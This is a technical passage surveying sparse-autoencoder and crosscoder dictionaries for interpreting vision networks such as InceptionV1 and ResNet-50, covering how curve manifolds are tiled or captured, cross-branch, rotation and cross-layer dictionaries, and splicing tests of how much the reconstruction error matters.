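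The InceptionV1 result looks like tiling, but the latents could be duplicates, because an L1 penalty does little to discourage copies. If a latent has a coefficient of 5, two identical latents with coefficients of 2 and 3 give the same reconstruction and the same penalty. The Gemma Scope dictionaries use JumpReLU with a penalty on L0, the number of active latents, and using two copies in place of one latent raises L0 from 1 to 2. The difference between the two sets of dictionaries may therefore come from their penalties rather than from the difference between images and text.

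Synthetic curves could help distinguish duplicates from tiles, because duplicates would respond most strongly at the same orientation and tiles at slightly different ones. Training a TopK dictionary on the same activations would also help, because an active duplicate would waste one of the k allowed activations. Michaud and colleagues report neither test, and they leave open whether real dictionaries are in the harmful regime.

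### Capture, shattering and dilution

More recent work asks how a dictionary divides a manifold, as well as how many latents it uses. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, distinguish three cases:

| Case | Latents used for the manifold | Which of them fire at one point |
|---|---|---|
| Capture | no more than its subspace has dimensions | the same small group everywhere |
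| Shattering | many more | one or a few, with little overlap between regions |
| Dilution | many more | a group that changes gradually and overlaps with its neighbours |

All three can reconstruct the activations well, so a low FVU doesn't distinguish them. Bhalla and colleagues prove that capture is possible if the dictionary contains k directions that span the manifold's k-dimensional subspace, the reconstruction error is small, and no two directions in the dictionary have a cosine similarity of 1/(2k − 1) or more. For a circle, that limit is 1/3. The proof also assumes an idealised procedure for choosing the coefficients instead of a trained encoder. The mixed3b dictionary has so many near-identical neighbours that it is far outside these conditions, so the theorem doesn't guarantee capture there.

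They then trained TopK dictionaries of 512 latents on synthetic data with 128 dimensions. The data contained 48 manifolds, including circles, spheres, spirals and Möbius strips, and each vector was the sum of points from four of them. The dictionaries captured the manifolds best when k, the number of active latents, was near 4. At lower k, they shattered the manifolds across unrelated groups of latents, and at higher k they diluted them. A dictionary with more active latents can therefore have a lower FVU but describe each manifold less coherently. The synthetic data was probably easier to capture than a real layer's activations, because the 48 subspaces have 126 dimensions in total and could fit in the space without superposition.

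Bhalla and colleagues found dilution when they tested five types of dictionary on the language model Llama 3.1 8B, using quantities such as temperature, colour and the day of the week. For each manifold, they added latents one at a time, starting with the most useful. The reconstruction kept improving well after the number of latents exceeded the number of dimensions the manifold occupies. When the quantity was the calendar year, some latents fired on years with the same last digit, and others followed the decade. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a plain-language account from the company where many of the researchers work, gives the example of temperature, where one latent fires for cold weather and another for extreme heat. Both labels are accurate, but a reader couldn't tell from them that the network represents temperature on a continuous scale.

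These results also weaken the nearest-neighbour test. For colours, days and temperature, cosine similarity between directions did not reveal which latents belonged to the same manifold. Statistics on which latents fire together worked much better, although this comparison used only three latents per manifold. So the scarcity of near-identical neighbours in Gemma Scope is weak evidence that its dictionaries don't fragment manifolds. In InceptionV1, the same statistics could show whether the curve latents form a group, and researchers could check the answer against synthetic curves.

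Curvature may also limit how far a wider dictionary can reduce the error. *The Geometric Wall* (2026) fits scaling curves to 844 Gemma Scope dictionaries from all 68 layers of two Gemma 2 models and relates the curves to the geometry of each layer's activations. In the six layers with enough widths to estimate a limit, the order of the layers by remaining error matched their order by geometry. This is consistent with straight directions failing to fully reconstruct activations on a curved surface, but it is a correlation across six language-model layers. Nobody appears to have fitted such curves to dictionaries trained on a convolutional network.

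### One block for all the curves

Another approach is to change what a dictionary entry is. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, replace each direction with a block of b orthogonal directions. If D_g holds the directions of block g, the version they used for InceptionV1 computes

$$z_g = c\,D_g^{\top}x, \qquad \hat{x} = \sum_{g \in S} D_g\,z_g$$

Here c is a single learned scale, and S contains the k blocks whose coefficient vectors z_g are longest. The length of z_g measures how strongly a concept is present, and the direction of z_g gives the concept's value, such as the orientation of a curve. Sparsity limits the number of active blocks but not the coefficients inside them, which can be negative, so there is no benefit to tiling the inside of a block.

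On synthetic data, a single block explained 93 to 97 percent of the variance of its matching manifold, close to the possible 99 percent. An ordinary TopK dictionary explained about 53 percent, even though Fel, Jacobs and colleagues allowed it as many latents as the manifold had dimensions. The data had real superposition, since the subspaces of its 128 features had nearly twice as many dimensions in total as the space containing them. However, the data matched the block model's assumptions exactly, so the comparison favours blocks.

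Fel, Jacobs and colleagues ran a more informative experiment on InceptionV1. They rotated synthetic curves through a full turn and compared the responses of neurons, ordinary latents and blocks. Each neuron or latent responded to a narrow range of orientations, while a single 16-dimensional block responded to all of them. They then split the block's output into harmonics, which are components that repeat once, twice or more during a full turn of the curve. The circle in the toy model would have only the first harmonic.

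| Share of variance | First harmonic | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original curve response | 43.6% | 25.9% | 16.8% | 7.4% |
| Output of the block | 58.9% | 18.3% | 12.0% | 7.2% |
| Control with noise | 65.6% | 0.04% | 0.04% | 0.04% |

For the control, they passed an artificial circle through the same block and added noise equal in size to the part of the real response outside the first harmonic. The higher harmonics almost disappeared, so those in the real response come from the network rather than the block. The second and third harmonics each make up a larger share of the original response than of the block's output, so the block seems to under-represent some of the finer detail about orientation.

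Each of these harmonics fills a plane, so the first three occupy six dimensions. The toy dictionaries stopped at two latents per dimension, and at that ratio an ordinary dictionary would have about 12 curve latents. Finding a hundred curve detectors would therefore be a sign of runaway tiling, but finding a dozen would not. The mixed3b dictionary has enough latents for either, and counting the ones that respond to curves would be a better test than measuring the similarity of neighbouring directions.

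Fel, Jacobs and colleagues conclude that the many separate curve detectors come from the method rather than the network, but their evidence is incomplete. A 16-dimensional block has room for the axes of all ten known curve neurons, so it could cover every orientation without showing anything new about how the network combines them. Stronger evidence is that training grouped the orientations without labels. But the network's own neurons also divide up the circle, and the next layer's weights act on those neurons one by one. Showing that the network uses orientation as a single variable would require changing the angle inside the block and checking that later layers respond as they would to a rotated curve. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues moved along manifolds in this way in the image generator SDXL, and the images changed smoothly, but they report no such test on InceptionV1.

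Their other vision results come from DINOv3, a transformer. Blocks there used about three dimensions on average, even when 16 were available. Blocks also describe activations more compactly, mainly because there are fewer entries to specify. Choosing 16 blocks of three directions from 10,000 takes about 168 bits, whereas choosing 48 separate latents from 30,000 takes about 511. In images of 3D models under a moving sun, one block's strength followed how much light fell on the object, whatever the object was. An ordinary dictionary might need separate latents for different levels of light.

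Tiling doesn't destroy the geometry, though. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) argues that curved structure is compatible with features that each have a single direction. It identifies sets of latents related to months or colours in a dictionary of 131,072 latents trained on Gemini embeddings, and shows that their coefficients alone reveal geometric structure. Separate curve latents could likewise preserve orientation as a group. But it is hard to know which latents belong together, and how many of them take the place of latents for rarer features. Group crosscoders address the first problem by training one dictionary on activations from rotated copies of the same image.

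## Dictionaries trained across branches, rotations, positions and layers

The curve latents in mixed3b can fire on the same activation vector, but a contour that crosses five neighbouring positions is harder to recover from a dictionary that takes one vector at a time. Suppose the contour is straight and each of its five vectors contains the same edge direction at strength 1. An ordinary dictionary can reconstruct all five perfectly by activating its edge latent five times. No latent represents the contour, and the five coefficients would be the same if the vectors were scattered across the feature map.

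Later layers lose no information in this case because the reconstruction is exact. A filter in the next layer that responds to three edges in a row still responds. The contour is missing only from the list of active latents, which contains five separate edges. A reader has to work out from their positions that they form a line.

Researchers have tried to capture larger patterns by expanding a dictionary's input to include all of a layer's branches, rotated copies of an image, neighbouring positions, or several layers. Not all of these approaches have been applied to convolutional networks.

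### Branches

Gorton's original dictionary for mixed3b covered only the 96 channels of the 5×5 branch, a fifth of the layer's 480. This saved computation. Gorton also had reason to think it would do little harm, because a network with limited space should put each feature in the branch with the smallest filters that can capture it, so most features should be within one branch.

A later experiment gave evidence against this. Gorton trained a dictionary on all of mixed3b and measured how much of each latent's direction lay in the 5×5 branch, ignoring negative weights. The most specialised latent had about 80 percent of its positive weight there, and some had almost none. Gorton concludes that many features probably combine channels from several branches, which is called cross-branch superposition, and that a dictionary trained on a single branch will not reveal such features.

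The latents from the original dictionary are still valid, and the curve detectors are probably the least affected. Curve detectors were disproportionately common among the latents that concentrate in the 5×5 branch. In preliminary experiments on later layers, mixed4e looked similar to mixed3b. In mixed5b, a small fraction of latents concentrated strongly in the 5×5 branch, but most were more spread out.

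A dictionary for one branch can also merge features that are distinct in the whole layer. Suppose two features have unit-length directions, each with a part of length 0.8 in the 5×5 branch and 0.6 in the other branches. If the 5×5 parts are identical and the other parts are at right angles, the two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.64, or an angle of about 50 degrees, but no dictionary for the 5×5 branch alone could separate them.

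However, a latent that spans two branches doesn't prove that the network has a single feature spanning both. The sparsity penalty favours merging features that often occur together, as it did with dogs and spots. If a curve feature in the 5×5 branch often fires alongside a texture feature in the 3×3 branch, a whole-layer dictionary may learn one latent for both. Some of the spread Gorton measured could come from this merging.

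*Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* follows Gorton's advice by training autoencoders on whole layers, from mixed4a to mixed4e, then looks for latents that lean towards one branch. In mixed4a, those in the 5×5 branch respond to complex geometric shapes. In mixed4b, many respond to animals in a particular pose or on one side of the picture, and by mixed4d and mixed4e they respond to particular species. Colour latents in mixed4d lean towards the 1×1 branch, which makes sense because detecting a colour doesn't require neighbouring positions. Bozoukov offers these as examples of a trend, not as a full survey.

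Judging how specialised these latents are requires a chance baseline. Bozoukov describes one animal latent in mixed4c as specialised because about 40 percent of its "total norm" comes from the 5×5 branch. That branch supplies 64 of the layer's 512 channels, so a random direction would have an eighth of its squared length there, or 35 percent of its length (√(1/8)). The latent's 40 percent is barely above the chance level if it is a share of length, but more than three times the chance level if it is a share of squared length.

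The same ambiguity affects the latents for animal parts in mixed4d, where the share is between 0.4 and 0.6. Bozoukov takes this to mean that the 5×5 branch represents most of each feature. But if the share is measured in length, 0.6 is only 0.36 of the squared length, and the other branches would hold the rest. Gorton's most specialised latent is well above chance whether the share is measured in length or squared length, since a random direction would have 45 percent of its length and 20 percent of its squared length in the 5×5 branch of mixed3b.

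### Rotations and reflections

A dictionary trained on a whole layer still learns a separate latent for each orientation of a curve, without any indication that these latents are related. Gorton (2024), in *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry*, addresses this by training on transformed copies of each image. The copies are 16 rotations of the image, 22.5 degrees apart, and the same 16 rotations of its mirror image.

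For each image, the method samples positions in mixed3b, favoring those with large activations. It then tracks each position as the image rotates, so that all 32 activation vectors describe the same part of the scene. Positions near the corners would leave the frame during a rotation, so the method samples only from a central circle of the feature map.

The encoder gets only the vector x₀ from the original image. The decoder has to produce all 32 vectors, stacked into one long vector x of 32 × 480 = 15,360 numbers:

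$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e x_0 + b_e), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d f + b_d$$

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x-\hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i\,\|W_{d,i}\|$$

Here f is the vector of coefficients, and W_{d,i} is the direction of latent i. This direction has 32 blocks, one for each transformation. If a latent responds to curves that open upwards, its first block is the layer's usual response to such a curve, and the block for a quarter turn is the layer's response to the same curve on its side. Each latent's direction describes how the layer's response to a feature changes as the image turns.

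Two latents belong to the same family if rearranging the blocks of one gives the other. The similarity between latents i and j is the best match over all rearrangements:

$$S_{ij} = \max_{g}\; \cos\left(W_{d,i},\; g\,W_{d,j}\right)$$

where g runs over the 32 transformations. A version with four rotations shows why this helps. Let u, r, d and l be the layer's responses to curves that open up, right, down and left, and suppose they are at right angles to one another. The latent for upward curves has the blocks (u, r, d, l), and the latent for rightward curves has (r, d, l, u). Their ordinary cosine similarity is zero because no block matches. Shifting the second latent's blocks by one place makes the two identical, so S is 1.

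Gorton used this similarity to draw a two-dimensional map of the latents with UMAP, a method that tries to keep near neighbours together. The latents formed separate clusters that largely matched the families earlier researchers found by studying neurons. One cluster, for divots and corners, ran from angular shapes to curved ones. A similar map of an ordinary SAE for mixed3b showed structure within families, such as the curves, but the boundaries between families were blurred.

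The two maps differ in their similarity measure as well as their training method. The group crosscoder's map used the best match over 32 transformations, while the SAE's map used plain cosine similarity, which can't recognise rotated versions of a latent. A fairer comparison would give both dictionaries the same advantage. Gorton describes a way to do this for an SAE by recording each latent's activations on every rotated image, then rearranging those records instead of the blocks. Gorton tried this first but doesn't give the results, and notes that the records become very long. Without those results, the clusters could come from the similarity measure as much as from the dictionary.

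In a second test, Gorton compared the blocks within each latent and plotted their similarities. A curve detector's blocks match again only after a full turn, while a line detector's match after a half turn, as expected, because a line looks the same upside down. This is a useful check because the loss has no term for curves or lines.

Most of the evidence is visual, and Gorton reports no numbers for reconstruction quality. Gorton also trained these dictionaries for only one pass through ImageNet, compared with roughly 500 for the earlier ones.

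The group crosscoder also doesn't reduce the number of latents. Its encoder gets only the untransformed image, so a curve that opens upwards and one that opens to the right still need separate latents, each with 32 blocks. The method does make it easier to see that those latents are related.

Erdogan and Lucic (2025), in *Equivariant Sparse Autoencoders*, try to give all orientations a single latent. They train the SAE to return the activations of the original image when its input comes from a rotated copy:

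$$\mathcal{L} = \|a(I) - \mathrm{SAE}(a(gI))\|^2$$

Here a(I) is the activation vector for image I, and gI is the rotated image. This is one of three versions of the loss, all of which favor latents that stay the same when the image is rotated. A separate matrix M maps the activations of an image to those of its rotated copy, and applying M twice corresponds to rotating the image twice.

The approach requires rotation to act roughly linearly on the activations, which Erdogan and Lucic tested for quarter turns. In a small convolutional network for images of shapes, M explained 99.3 percent of the variance in the rotated activations, while assuming that rotation changes nothing explained 17.6 percent. In a ConvNeXt for galaxy images, the figures were 94.2 and 90.8 percent, so the activations there were already nearly insensitive to rotation, which left less variance for M to explain.

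Erdogan and Lucic compared their dictionaries with ordinary SAEs, archetypal SAEs and group crosscoders. On the galaxy network, a simple classifier identified galaxy types more accurately from their dictionaries' latents than from those of any other method, although an ordinary SAE reconstructed the activations better. A galaxy's type doesn't depend on its orientation, so this task suits latents that discard orientation. The classifier's accuracy shows that the latents carry useful information about the image, but not that the network itself separates a shape from its angle.

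### Positions

The contour from the start of this section needs a dictionary whose entries cover several positions. Signal-processing researchers have long had one, called convolutional sparse coding. Each entry, or atom, is a small patch, and the method can place it anywhere in the signal. For a feature map X it would give

$$X \approx \sum_j \phi_j * z_j, \qquad \mathcal{L} = \Big\|X-\sum_j \phi_j * z_j\Big\|^2 + \lambda\sum_j \|z_j\|_1$$

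The atom φ_j might cover 3 by 3 positions and all C channels. The map z_j holds one coefficient for each place the atom could go, and nearly all of them are zero. The symbol ∗ stands for convolution, which here means pasting a copy of the atom at each active place, scaled by the coefficient there, and adding up the copies. Ghosh, Low and colleagues (2026) explain in *Dictionary Learning under Symmetries via Group Representations* that this is the same as ordinary dictionary learning, except that every shifted copy of an atom must also be in the dictionary.

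An ordinary dictionary on a feature map is the special case in which each patch covers one position. It applies the same directions everywhere, so it doesn't need separate latents for an edge on the left of the image and the same edge on the right. It can still need several latents for one object, because each activation vector in a deep layer depends on a large area of the image, and neighbouring areas overlap. An eye in the middle of one area is near the right-hand edge of the area to its left. If the layer responds differently in these two cases, the dictionary needs a separate latent for each offset of the eye. A 3 by 3 atom could store the responses at all nine positions and represent them with one coefficient.

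Some of Bozoukov's latents in mixed4b respond to animals only on the left or only on the right, so they could be shifted copies like these, though nobody appears to have checked. Even patch atoms wouldn't remove every copy. Neighbouring positions in mixed3b are 8 pixels apart in the image, so moving an eye by 4 pixels doesn't move its response by a whole position, and the original and shifted eyes could still need different atoms.

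An ordinary dictionary represents the contour with five coefficients of 1, for a total of 5. An atom that covers the whole contour consists of five equal vectors, and scaling it to length one makes its coefficient √5, or about 2.24. The reconstruction is equally good, but the L1 penalty falls by more than half and the number of active coefficients falls from five to one. The lower penalty could also cause absorption, because an atom for short edges might stop firing wherever a short edge is part of a longer contour.

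Patch atoms also make encoding harder. A contour atom shifted one position along the contour still overlaps four of the original's five vectors, so the two have a cosine similarity of 0.8. An encoder that computes each coefficient separately would activate the atom strongly at several neighbouring positions when one activation would be enough. To avoid this, each coefficient has to depend on the others, so these methods usually solve an optimisation problem for each input instead of making a single pass through an encoder. Patch atoms are also larger. On mixed3b, a 3 by 3 atom has 4,320 numbers instead of 480.

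*Group Invariant Dictionary Learning* (Soh, 2020) tests a shift rule that matches the data, using 1,000 artificial signals of 30 numbers each, made by adding up shifted copies of a few patterns. An algorithm with the shift rule recovered the true dictionary in about 30 iterations, while ordinary dictionary learning had not recovered it after 100. The gain on feature maps would probably be smaller, because an SAE already uses the same directions at every position, whereas Soh's ordinary method had to learn every shift separately. Soh also found that the rule helps most when data is scarce, which is not a problem with ImageNet.

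No published dictionary appears to use patch atoms for the activations of a convolutional network. The closest may be a dictionary that Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) use on the vision model DINOv3 in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*. The dictionary's encoder is a convolution, so the coefficients at each position also depend on neighbouring positions, but its decoder works on each position separately.

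This design would only partly solve the problem of representing the contour. The encoder could distinguish an edge inside a long contour from an isolated dash and activate a different latent for each. But every direction still covers a single position, so the contour would still take five coefficients. With a 1×1 filter, the design becomes an ordinary SAE, which would make it easy to measure how much the neighbours contribute.

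### Layers

A feature can also span several layers of a network, either because it persists from one layer to the next or because several layers build it together. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the first case with two features present in five successive layers of a transformer. From the third layer on, the network combines them into a third feature. With a separate dictionary for each layer, describing this takes 5 + 5 + 3 = 13 latents, and most arrows in a diagram of their influence on one another run from a feature to itself. Three latents would be enough if each could cover several layers.

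The crosscoder that Lindsey and colleagues propose does this by giving each latent one coefficient and a separate direction in every layer. With a^l for the activation vector at layer l,

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_l W^l_{enc}\,a^l + b_{enc}\Big), \qquad \hat{a}^l = W^l_{dec}\,f + b^l_{dec}$$

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_l \|a^l-\hat{a}^l\|^2 + \lambda\sum_i f_i \sum_l \|W^l_{dec,i}\|$$

The penalty sums the lengths of a latent's directions over all layers, so a latent with directions of length one in four layers adds as much to the penalty as four separate latents with the same coefficient. Sharing one latent across the layers helps because the number of latents is limited, and it frees the other three for other features.

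Lindsey and colleagues tested this on an 18-layer transformer. For the same total number of latents, the crosscoder had a much lower loss than 18 separate SAEs, but it needed about twice as much computation as the SAEs to reach a given loss. Most latents were strongest in one layer and faded gradually on either side. Their directions also drifted from layer to layer, often while the latents were still strong.

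This drift is a problem for a simpler design, the multi-layer SAE, which trains one dictionary on the vectors from every layer, treating each vector as a separate example. A feature counts as the same across layers only if it keeps the same direction. Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024), in *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, expected latents to switch on at some layer of a language model and stay on. Over many tokens, a typical latent fired at several layers, but for any single token it was more likely to fire at just one.

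The crosscoder suits convolutional networks better than the multi-layer SAE. It has separate weights for each layer, so it can combine layers with different numbers of channels, such as mixed3a and mixed3b. A multi-layer SAE needs each channel to mean the same thing in every layer. The shortcuts in ResNet-50 make that plausible within one stage, but we have no reason to expect it in InceptionV1. A crosscoder would still have to match up positions between layers whose grids differ in size. The layers from mixed4a to mixed4e avoid this problem because their maps are all 14 by 14.

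The best example of a persistent feature comes from Bozoukov, who found very similar latents in mixed4b and mixed4c, including ones for animals that face left or right, and suggests that the network copies these features from one layer to the next. Part of the evidence is a small circuit, which Bozoukov traced by removing a latent's most closely related activation vector, finding the vector in the next layer that changes most, and picking the latent that best matches it. The circuit runs from latents for left-facing and right-facing animals in mixed4b to one for animal faces in mixed4c, and then to latents for white fur and dogs' legs in mixed4d. All of these latents lean towards the 5×5 branch.

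The rest of the evidence is a pair of UMAP projections in which the directions from the two layers form similar rings. This only weakly supports copying, because two sets of directions can have a similar layout without matching one to one. The circuit is more specific evidence, but it follows only the strongest link at each step, and Bozoukov doesn't report how often such links join different branches. Comparing activations would be a more direct test. If the network copies a feature, the two latents should fire at the same positions in the same images, and a crosscoder would tend to represent both with a single latent.

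Bozoukov describes the findings as examples of cross-layer superposition, but copying fits InceptionV1 better. Lindsey and colleagues use the term for features that several layers represent jointly, each supplying a part. Transformers allow this because every layer adds its output to a running total, so a later layer can use both parts, and two successive layers behave almost like parallel branches. InceptionV1 has no running total, so mixed4b's output can reach mixed4d only through mixed4c, and mixed4d never receives separate parts of a feature from the two layers. ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt do have shortcuts, so they are better places to look for features of this kind.

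A crosscoder wouldn't necessarily find them, however. Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026), in *fmxcoders*, trained crosscoders on eight layers of four language models. The latents seemed to span the layers, because their directions had similar lengths in nearly all of them. The researchers then set one layer's input to zero at a time and measured how much each latent's activation changed. They summarised the result as

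$$\text{functional coherence} = \frac{c_1 + c_2 + \dots + c_8}{\max_l\, c_l}$$

where c_l is the change caused by removing layer l. The score is 8 if a latent depends equally on every layer and 1 if it depends on only one. The average was about 2, although the same formula gave more than 7 when it used the lengths of the directions.

Their remedy builds every latent's weights from a small set of patterns across layers, and hides random layers from the encoder during training while still requiring the decoder to reconstruct them. This roughly doubled the average coherence and cut the reconstruction error by 25 to 50 percent. But low coherence isn't always a fault. If a feature persists unchanged through eight layers, the encoder can detect it from one of them and the decoder can still reconstruct it in all eight. Demou and colleagues' better argument for coherence is that latents that depended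 on many layers tended to detect concepts such as US states, while those that depended on one tended to detect digits or punctuation.

The same test would be useful for branches. Gorton and Bozoukov both use the weights in a latent's direction to judge whether it spans several branches, and this kind of measure proved misleading across layers. Setting the 5×5 branch to zero at the encoder's input and recording how much each latent changes would show which latents depend on that branch.

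No one seems to have trained a crosscoder across the layers of a convolutional classifier yet. *SharedSAE* comes closest, with one dictionary for four attention blocks of the image generator SDXL, whose U-Net is partly convolutional. A small adapter for each block adjusts the activations before they reach the shared encoder. All four blocks use the same latents, so a concept can be tracked across them. As the image takes shape, activity related to a concept moves from the earliest of the four blocks to the middle and later ones. Some of the agreement between blocks comes from training, because one loss term pulls their average codes together.

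The shared dictionary's lower reconstruction error is also weaker evidence for sharing than it appears, because the shared and separate dictionaries were trained and tested on different versions of the generator. The version used for the separate dictionaries produces an image in one step, while the one used for the shared dictionary takes 50.

A transcoder is a related design that uses a sparse set of latents to predict a layer's output from its input, instead of reconstructing the layer's activations. In a cross-layer transcoder, those latents also help predict the outputs of later layers. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) compares the two on a vision transformer by substituting their predictions for the real outputs. With both, the network's accuracy stayed close to normal when predictions replaced only the last few layers' outputs, but fell when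 they replaced every layer's output at every patch.

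## Testing how much of the computation the residual carries

Running a network on a dictionary's output tests whether the network still works, which the FVU can't measure. With an ordinary dictionary, researchers do this by splicing, which means replacing a layer's activations with their reconstruction and running the remaining layers as usual. If the predictions barely change, the later layers needed little of what the residual contained.

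### Variance and importance

The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) weights each direction by its variance, but a direction's effect on later layers depends on their filters. Suppose 99 percent of a layer's variance lies along a brightness direction that the classifier ignores, and 1 percent lies along a direction that separates spaniels from terriers. A dictionary that reconstructs only the brightness direction has an FVU of 0.01 but loses the information that separates the two breeds.

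For a small residual r, the change in the network's loss L is approximately

$$\Delta L \approx -\nabla L \cdot r$$

where ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the activation vector. Only the part of the residual that lies along the gradient matters. In the three-channel example, the residual was (0.4, −0.3, 0). A later filter with weights (0.6, 0.8, 0) gives the same output with or without it, because 0.24 − 0.24 = 0. A filter with weights (0.8, −0.6, 0) loses 0.5, the residual's full length.

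Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues (2025), in *FACE*, found this mismatch in two convolutional classifiers. They used non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) to describe the activations of each class with 25 nonnegative directions. They then ran the classifier's last layer on the reconstructions and measured the KL divergence, which is zero if the predicted probabilities stay the same and grows as they move apart. The comparison covered three versions of NMF. ICE comes from Zhang, Madumal and colleagues (2020), in *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors*. CRAFT works on crops of the images, and FACE adds the KL divergence to the training loss. On ImageNet, the results were:

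| Method | ResNet-34, squared error | ResNet-34, KL divergence | MobileNetV2, squared error | MobileNetV2, KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICE | 0.296 | 0.359 | 0.117 | 0.469 |
| CRAFT | 0.451 | 0.240 | 0.191 | 0.400 |
| FACE | 0.497 | 0.220 | 0.180 | 0.221 |

In both networks, ICE has the smallest squared error but changes the predictions most. Reconstructions can even change the top class. The network classified all of the original train images correctly, but only 40 percent of them when it ran on CRAFT's reconstructions.

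These factorisations are much cruder than a dictionary with thousands of latents. Squared error can also be a good guide within a single method. In language models, Gao and colleagues found that KL divergence falls smoothly as squared error falls when L0 stays fixed and only the width changes. But the relationship can differ between layers. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), explained variance stayed substantial throughout a language model, but splicing did much more damage in layers 2 to 4 than in the first two layers.

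### Loss recovered

A splice needs something to compare its loss with. The usual reference points are the intact network and the network with the layer ablated, which normally means setting its activations to zero:

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{ablated}-L_{spliced}}{L_{ablated}-L_{intact}}$$

A score of 1 means that splicing in the reconstruction doesn't increase the loss, and a score of 0 means that the reconstruction is no better than setting the activations to zero. Suppose an ImageNet classifier has a loss of 0.9. With its final feature map set to zero, it performs at chance over a thousand classes, so its loss is about ln 1000, or 6.9. If the spliced loss is 1.2, the loss recovered is (6.9 − 1.2) / (6.9 − 0.9) = 0.95.

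The loss has risen by a third, even though the score is 95 percent. The score also depends on how badly the ablated network does. Replacing an intermediate layer's activations with zeros may make the network confidently wrong, because zeros are so unlike its normal activations. If that raised the ablated loss to 10, the same dictionary would score 97 percent. The GPT-4 dictionary that Gao and colleagues trained recovers 98.2 percent of the loss, yet the spliced model is only as good as one trained with a tenth of the computation. Reporting the original, spliced, and ablated losses avoids this problem.

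Information can also bypass the splice through other parts of a convolutional network. For example, splicing only the 5×5 branch of mixed3b leaves the layer's other three branches intact, so the loss could remain low even if the reconstruction is poor. Ablating the branch might not raise the loss much either, and the score would then be a ratio of two small differences. The same applies to splicing the output of one ResNet-50 block before the network adds the shortcut.

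A separate control replaces the residual with a random error of the same length to test whether the residual is unusually important for its size. If the splice hurts performance more than the random error does, the residual lies disproportionately along directions that the network uses. If it hurts performance less, the dictionary's errors lie mostly along directions to which the network is insensitive. The difference could be large because, in a layer with 2,048 channels, a random error of length 1 typically changes the output of a filter of length 1 by about 0.02 (1/√2048), while an error aligned with the filter changes it by 1.

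On a feature map, the control should also preserve how errors at different positions relate. Independent random errors partly cancel when the next layer adds them up, but real residuals may not. One solution is to apply the same random rotation to every residual in the image, which keeps their lengths and the angles between them.

### How errors combine across positions

The arithmetic of convolution and pooling determines how much the errors cancel. The results in this part are mathematical derivations, and nobody appears to have checked them against the residuals of a real dictionary.

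A 3×3 filter computes one output from nine activation vectors. If w_j holds its weights at position j, splicing changes the output y by

$$\hat{y}-y = -\sum_{j=1}^{9} w_j \cdot r_j$$

Suppose the weights are the same at all nine positions, and each term in the sum has an average of zero and a typical size (standard deviation) of s. If every pair of terms has correlation ρ, the typical size of the total error is

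$$3s\sqrt{1+8\rho}$$

Independent errors (ρ = 0) therefore grow threefold, and shared errors (ρ = 1) grow ninefold. Larger errors don't necessarily do more damage, because the filter also sums the signal. If the nine activation vectors are alike, the filter's response to them also grows ninefold, so shared errors stay the same size relative to that response and independent errors shrink to a third.

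A 3×3 filter that detects edges might have weights w in the left column, −w in the right column, and zero in the middle. Shared errors then cancel, while independent errors grow by a factor of √6, or about 2.4. A dictionary that makes the same error at every position could therefore leave the next layer's edge filters unaffected but distort the output of its texture filters. In ConvNeXt's 7×7 filters, with equal weights, independent errors grow sevenfold and shared errors grow 49-fold.

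Average pooling divides the sum by the number of positions. For a 7 by 7 map, the typical size of the error after pooling is

$$\frac{s}{7}\sqrt{1+48\rho}$$

Pooling shrinks the errors sevenfold at ρ = 0 and not at all at ρ = 1, as in the earlier comparison for ResNet-50. Even a weak correlation of ρ = 0.1 leaves a pooled error of 0.34s, more than twice the 0.14s that independent errors would leave.

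Real residuals are probably somewhat correlated across positions, since neighbouring positions often show the same thing. If the dictionary has no latent for a texture that covers half the image, the same direction is missing at all of those positions. Shrinkage from an L1 penalty is also systematic. Suppose λ = 1 and a grass latent is active at 30 of the 49 positions, at right angles to the other active directions. Its coefficient is 0.5 too low at each of them, so the pooled vector is about 0.31 too short along the grass direction. Pooling would reduce unstructured noise much more than it reduces these errors.

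For the last layer of ResNet-50, the effect on the class scores has an exact formula. If s_c is the score for class c (the weights v_c times the pooled vector, plus a constant) and r_p is the residual at position p, splicing changes the score by

$$\hat{s}_c-s_c = -v_c\cdot\bar{r}, \qquad \bar{r}=\frac{1}{49}\sum_{p=1}^{49} r_p$$

Zhang and colleagues also wrote the class score for NMF as the sum of a part from the reconstruction and a part from the pooled residual. This sum is exact because every step after the feature map is linear. The residual changes the top class only if it shifts another class's score relative to the top class's by more than the gap between the two.

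The predicted probabilities depend only on differences between class scores. With 1,000 classes, the differences between weight vectors span at most 999 dimensions, so at least 1,049 of the layer's 2,048 dimensions have no effect on the probabilities. A dictionary could miss everything in those dimensions and still recover all of the loss. A perfect splice at this layer would show that the dictionary keeps the information the classifier uses, but the dictionary could still lack latents for other properties that the layer represents.

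ConvNeXt has a normalisation step between pooling and the class weights. It subtracts the average over channels from the pooled vector and divides the result by its standard deviation, so the change in a class score depends on the whole vector as well as on the residual. The formula for ResNet-50 therefore doesn't apply directly. If a dictionary made every activation vector 5 percent shorter, ResNet-50's class scores, excluding the bias terms, would also shrink by 5 percent, while ConvNeXt's scores would barely change.

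### Splices at the final layer

Zhang and colleagues ran an early version of this test on the final feature map of ResNet-50. They reduced its 2,048 channels to between 5 and 50 directions using NMF, PCA or k-means clustering, then ran the classifier on the reconstructions. With 30 or more directions, accuracy fell by 2 to 5 percent for NMF and PCA. PCA stayed closest to the original predictions, and clustering did worst.

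The drop is surprisingly small for so few directions, but the test was lenient. Zhang and colleagues fitted a separate set of directions to each class, whereas a dictionary for the whole layer has to work for every class at once. They also counted only the top five classes as candidates.

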